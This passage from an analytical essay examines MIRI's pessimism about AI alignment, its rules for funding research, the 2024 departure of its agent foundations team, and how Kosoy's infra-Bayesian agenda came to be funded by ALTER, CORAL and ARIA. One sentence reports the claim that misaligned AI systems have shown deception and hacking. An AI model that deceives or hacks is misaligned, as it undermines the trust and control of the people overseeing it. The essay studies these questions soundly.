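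Bourgon's update gives some evidence of selection, describing MIRI as a group of people who "share a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges of AI. But Kwa joined because he was impressed by Hebbar and hoped to benefit from learning how Soares thought, not because he already agreed with Soares. MIRI may therefore attract people who are willing to take its leaders' views seriously, only some of whom later adopt those views.

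Sabien, who wrote with Yudkowsky and Soares in 2026, endorsed the position of their 2025 book as his own. He gave as a reason that MIRI's core predictions about misaligned AI were coming true, including those about deception and hacking. These events are evidence against the views of anyone who expected no such behavior, but they are less useful for choosing between a 30 percent and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, because people with either estimate could have expected them.

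Researchers outside MIRI who answered Bensinger's 2021 survey were far less pessimistic than MIRI, which suggests that evidence available to everyone doesn't explain MIRI's pessimism. MIRI's staff might have had private evidence. But Soares withheld most of his detailed models even from Kwa's team, because he thought the models could help people build more powerful AI. When those researchers accepted his conclusions, they were partly relying on his judgment. They also needed his approval to share the ideas he did tell them, which limited what they could say in public about why they agreed or disagreed.

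The last explanation in the table has clear support. The 2017 update uses "we" for its views, but according to a note, Soares set MIRI's strategy and was responsible for the update's ideas, although someone else wrote the text. In 2024, differences among staff appeared in footnotes and comments, while the main text was written on behalf of MIRI as a whole. This explains much of the unity that readers see, but not the high answers in 2021, which five people gave on their own behalf.

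Several of these explanations may be true at once. To separate them, someone would have to ask staff confidentially for their views when they join, some years later, and after they leave, and compare their answers with those of outsiders who have seen the same evidence. Staff and outsiders would also need to be asked separately whether a solution is reachable and whether it will come in time. The 2021 survey and the 2023 poll each recorded people's views only once.

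## What MIRI's funding and staffing decisions show

MIRI kept employing theorists and paying part of Kosoy's stipend after its leaders had stopped expecting alignment research to succeed in time. Rob Bensinger described the rule behind such decisions in an online discussion some time after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He said MIRI made sure that any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope" got funding if it didn't already have enough, whether or not the work happened at MIRI. He expected MIRI to make any idea with "a significant amount of hope" its new focus and put everything into it.

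Bensinger wrote that several research directions met the lower standard at the time, but none met the higher one. The 2017 program had once met the higher standard, and he thought there might still be a little hope for it. He had input from colleagues but was speaking for himself.

### Paying for work that will probably fail

An invented example shows why a funder might follow such a rule. Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on reducing the chance of human extinction. The first million dollars spent on a theoretical program supports the two people who understand the program best and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. After that, suitable researchers are hard to find, so each further million lowers it by only 0.1 points. Each million spent on policy lowers it by 0.4 points.

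| Spent on theory | Spent on policy | Fall in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | 4.0 points |
| $1 million | $9 million | 4.6 points |
| $10 million | $0 | 1.9 points |

The funder does best by giving $1 million to theory and focusing on policy, even though it thinks the theory has a 99% chance of making no difference. An outsider who sees the grant can infer only that the funder values the first million for theory at more than 0.4 points, so its actual estimate could be half a point or 20 points.

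The funder could later end the grant for two reasons. It might lower its estimate for theory from 1 point to 0.3, or it might raise its estimate for policy from 0.4 points to 1.2 without changing its estimate for theory. MIRI changed both estimates, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

### The agent foundations team leaves

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2024). In 2021 and 2022, it still gave what it called "smaller-scale support" to agent foundations and the 2017 program. As late as April 2024, MIRI said it was continuing to support various technical research programs.

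Two months later, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough.

MIRI's senior leaders had considered keeping the team, either by giving it a different focus or through fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles the money and legal duties of an independent project. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI. The leaders decided that parting ways made more sense, and the announcement gives no further reason.

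Sponsoring the team would have cost MIRI little, because the team would have run on restricted funding, meaning money that donors had given for that purpose alone. So MIRI's leaders probably had reasons besides saving money when they rejected sponsorship. They may have wanted to spare their own attention, or to keep MIRI's public message simple.

Some outsiders thought the separation would help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial positions and the theorists could raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. One person had drafted an open letter against the decision but, after talking with the team, concluded that the theorists would be better off with their own budget than in an organization that saw no hope in their work.

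Abram Demski (2024) was blunter than MIRI, writing in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that it had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, so the team's future was probably already in doubt when MIRI sent its April newsletter. By August 8 he had been unemployed for over a month, had no grant, and had opened a page where readers could pay him directly.

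Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told Demski to continue roughly the same research. He planned to keep studying when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety, and when one intelligence can trust another. His colleagues' advice is some evidence that people at MIRI still valued the work, though they may only have thought it suited him better than anything else.

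Demski also complained about MIRI's secrecy. He said there had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he had never known what. He thought secret research went much more slowly because it got so little feedback, and noted that some at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, MIRI's secrecy caused part of the slow progress that its leaders later counted against alignment research. This would not apply to Kosoy, who published her work.

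The theorists had difficulty finding new support. A network called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little, and it seemed the researchers would still have to apply for money separately.

In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, an employee speaking personally defended the organization's past research. They called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. They also thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although essentially nothing came of it. These views are compatible with supporting the decision to end the work in 2024.

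### The theorists who remain at MIRI

In December 2024, MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", according to a member of its communications team who was answering a question from Roko (2024).

Its staff lists give some idea of how much less. An older list, *Our Team*, includes five full-time researchers on the foundations of reasoning and agency: Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Benya Fallenstein and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. It lists Kosoy separately as a research associate. By May 2026, only Eisenstat and Fallenstein of the five remained on MIRI's *Team* page, which no longer listed Kosoy or had a category for research associates.

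The 2026 list has 21 staff members below the leadership. Four are technical governance researchers, and many of the others work in communications or operations. On the older list, Eisenstat was studying logical uncertainty and Fallenstein how agents reason about future versions of themselves. On the 2026 list, both have the title "Research", which does not show whether they still work on those problems.

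### Who has paid for Kosoy's agenda

Kosoy was an outside associate of MIRI and once wrote that she was "not privy to its internal operation or secrets". MIRI's decision about its own team therefore did not settle whether it would go on paying her.

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated both of her $100,000 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, gave the fullest explanations for funding her. In November 2020 he admitted that he did not fully understand the agenda and had relied mainly on other people's opinions. Researchers at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave strongly positive references. Almost all the researchers he consulted thought her direction was worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising in the field. Habryka was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round.

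*April 2023*, the fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the second grant. The grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years. MIRI paid the other half, which must have been about $100,000, or $50,000 a year.

Yudkowsky was already deeply pessimistic by late 2021, yet MIRI shared the cost of two more years of Kosoy's work. This is the clearest case of pessimism and support coexisting. The payment fits Bensinger's rule because it was small and did not require MIRI to change its focus.

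Habryka's reasons for the second grant also show how someone can support the agenda without expecting it to succeed. He guessed that it would mainly help by exposing confusions and mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, which would help other researchers choose among approaches to alignment. He was not very confident in this guess because he was again deferring to others. MIRI researchers were among the referees in 2020, so the fund's support is not fully independent of MIRI's.

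Other organizations began to support work on the agenda as MIRI changed direction. In mid-2024, ALTER, an Israeli charity that works mostly on AI policy, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel "in the midst of MIRI shifting focus away from mathematical AI safety". Gergely Szucs was also working there on infra-Bayesianism. By the end of the year, ALTER itself employed Kosoy with money from the British agency ARIA. ARIA's contract was with Ashgro, an American fiscal sponsor, and ALTER was a subcontractor. Kosoy led the research and managed the team in the United States.

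By mid-2025 her group had become CORAL, a separate organization based in Delaware, according to ALTER, which still gave it some administrative help. Szucs had decided to leave to pursue interests outside mathematics and alignment.

ARIA has narrower aims for Kosoy's work than Kosoy does. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* program aims to have AI agents model critical systems and verify that they are safe. Kosoy's project is one of 22 on the program's underlying theory, and ARIA does not publish how much it receives. The theorists develop mathematical languages for describing the world, including different kinds of uncertainty. Credal sets could be useful for that even if nobody ever built Physicalist Superimitation.

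CORAL's undated funding request on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, is the best source on its budget. Kosoy wrote that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had given their contributions to Kosoy personally. If MIRI was still contributing $50,000 a year, it was providing about an eighth of the total.

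In her request, which raised no money, Kosoy named only herself and Appel as the team, so she probably wrote it in mid-2025 or later, after Szucs had left. If so, some of MIRI's money was still supporting her after the agent foundations team had gone, although MIRI may have promised it earlier.

The funders thanked in three papers show MIRI's part in the agenda coming to an end.

| Paper | Date | Funders thanked |
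|---|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | May 2024 | MIRI, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a Hebrew University scholarship |
| Appel and Kosoy | June 2025 | MIRI, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation |
| *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* | October 2026 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving |

The Long-Term Future Fund is legally part of Effective Ventures, which also ran the donor lottery. Appel and Kosoy do not give dates for MIRI's support in the 2025 paper, and researchers often thank funders who paid for an earlier stage of the work. If the two-year stipend began when the Long-Term Future Fund made its grant, it ended between January 2024 and April 2025. The acknowledgment therefore does not prove that MIRI was still providing funding when the paper came out.

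In mid-2026, ALTER reported that Kosoy and her team had support until about the end of 2027 from ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). ALTER still paid Kosoy's salary but described the work as "substantively separate" from its own. By October 2026, CORAL had another researcher, Vinayak Pathak, despite the failed request. The agenda had continued after MIRI's support ended, but Kosoy expected her plan to take far longer than the funding would last.

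### How much a grant reveals about belief

Funders often change their decisions even when their opinion of the research stays the same. The Long-Term Future Fund had less money at the end of 2022 and became more selective. Bergal and colleagues estimated that under the new standard the fund would have turned down 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. The same proposal could therefore have been funded in the spring and rejected in the winter, even if the evaluators thought equally well of it both times.

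Rejections can also have little to do with the work. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave ALTER a small early grant but nothing in its main round, which had too many applicants. One evaluator objected that Israel was not a priority country, and another found organizations with several priorities hard to assess. The empty Manifund page is even harder to interpret, because nobody left a comment. Potential donors may have thought the agenda was hopeless or may never have read about it.

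Legal restrictions affect budgets too. ALTER did not consider iodized salt one of its highest priorities, but it paid a lobbyist to promote it in Israel, partly because it had income from contracts, which it could spend on lobbying more easily than grants. In 2025, by contrast, ALTER's new grants could pay only for work on AI policy. MIRI's charitable status limits what it can do in Washington, so its spending there may understate how much its leaders value policy.

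A lack of money no longer explains why MIRI does so little theory. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these would fund CORAL for about 40 years at $400,000 a year. MIRI's donors may well have given because of its work on policy and communication, and might object if it spent their money on mathematics. But with reserves about three times as large as before, MIRI could afford to support a theorist or two if its leaders wanted to.

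The payments to Kosoy therefore show little about MIRI's optimism. They show that MIRI didn't think her work was worthless, but it could have given the work almost any chance of success above zero. The decision to turn down fiscal sponsorship is better evidence of lost hope, since MIRI could have kept the team without paying for it. Even then, the leaders were judging the team's work, not Kosoy's agenda.

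### Funding the research that a pause is for

When MIRI announced the team's departure, a reader objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if people use the extra time. The reader asked why an organization that wants a pause would refuse even to sponsor research on the problems the pause is meant to allow time to solve. The reader added that if MIRI's leaders wanted to leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence, they should want to give those people as much earlier work as possible.

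Someone answering for MIRI said it still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "to want to keep supporting it ourselves", although the respondent thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI was now focusing on making a halt more likely and on improving public understanding, in case that helped someone think of a better plan. It remained open to other projects, including alignment research, if they were promising and suited to MIRI.

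This rule is stricter than the one Bensinger had described, under which a scrap of hope was enough to get an idea funded if it lacked money. By 2024, MIRI was declining to support work that at least one person there considered worthwhile, even though the researchers were looking for money. Either the leaders no longer saw even a scrap of hope in the work, or they now required more than that.

Another reader suggested judging strategies by a product:

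(length of the delay) × (rate of progress on alignment)

A hypothetical example using this formula shows when MIRI's choice makes sense. Suppose MIRI can either lengthen an expected 10-year delay by one year or add 5 units a year to the world's alignment research. If everyone else produces 100 units a year, MIRI should work on the delay, because the extra year gives a total of 11 × 100 = 1,100 units and the extra research gives 10 × 105 = 1,050. But if only one kind of research can solve the problem and everyone else produces just 10 units of it a year, MIRI should do that research, because the total is then 10 × 15 = 150 units, compared with 11 × 10 = 110 from the extra year.

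The answer therefore depends on how neglected the necessary research is. AFFINE's small grants suggest that agent foundations had few other funders when the team left. Theoretical work in general looks less neglected now that CORAL has support until about the end of 2027 and Resolution has a $160 million grant.

The objection is strongest for work that must be done in sequence. MIRI wants a halt to last until someone has solved alignment. If the solution requires 40 years of sequential work and researchers finish 10 of them before the halt begins, governments have to maintain it for 30 years instead of 40.

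This argument assumes that the early work is sound enough to build on. Yudkowsky doubts that people can do sound work at their current level of intelligence. If he is right, more intelligent successors might have to discard most of the early work, and MIRI would lose little by leaving it to other funders. If Kosoy is right that people can do sound work now, each year without funding adds a year to the halt MIRI wants.
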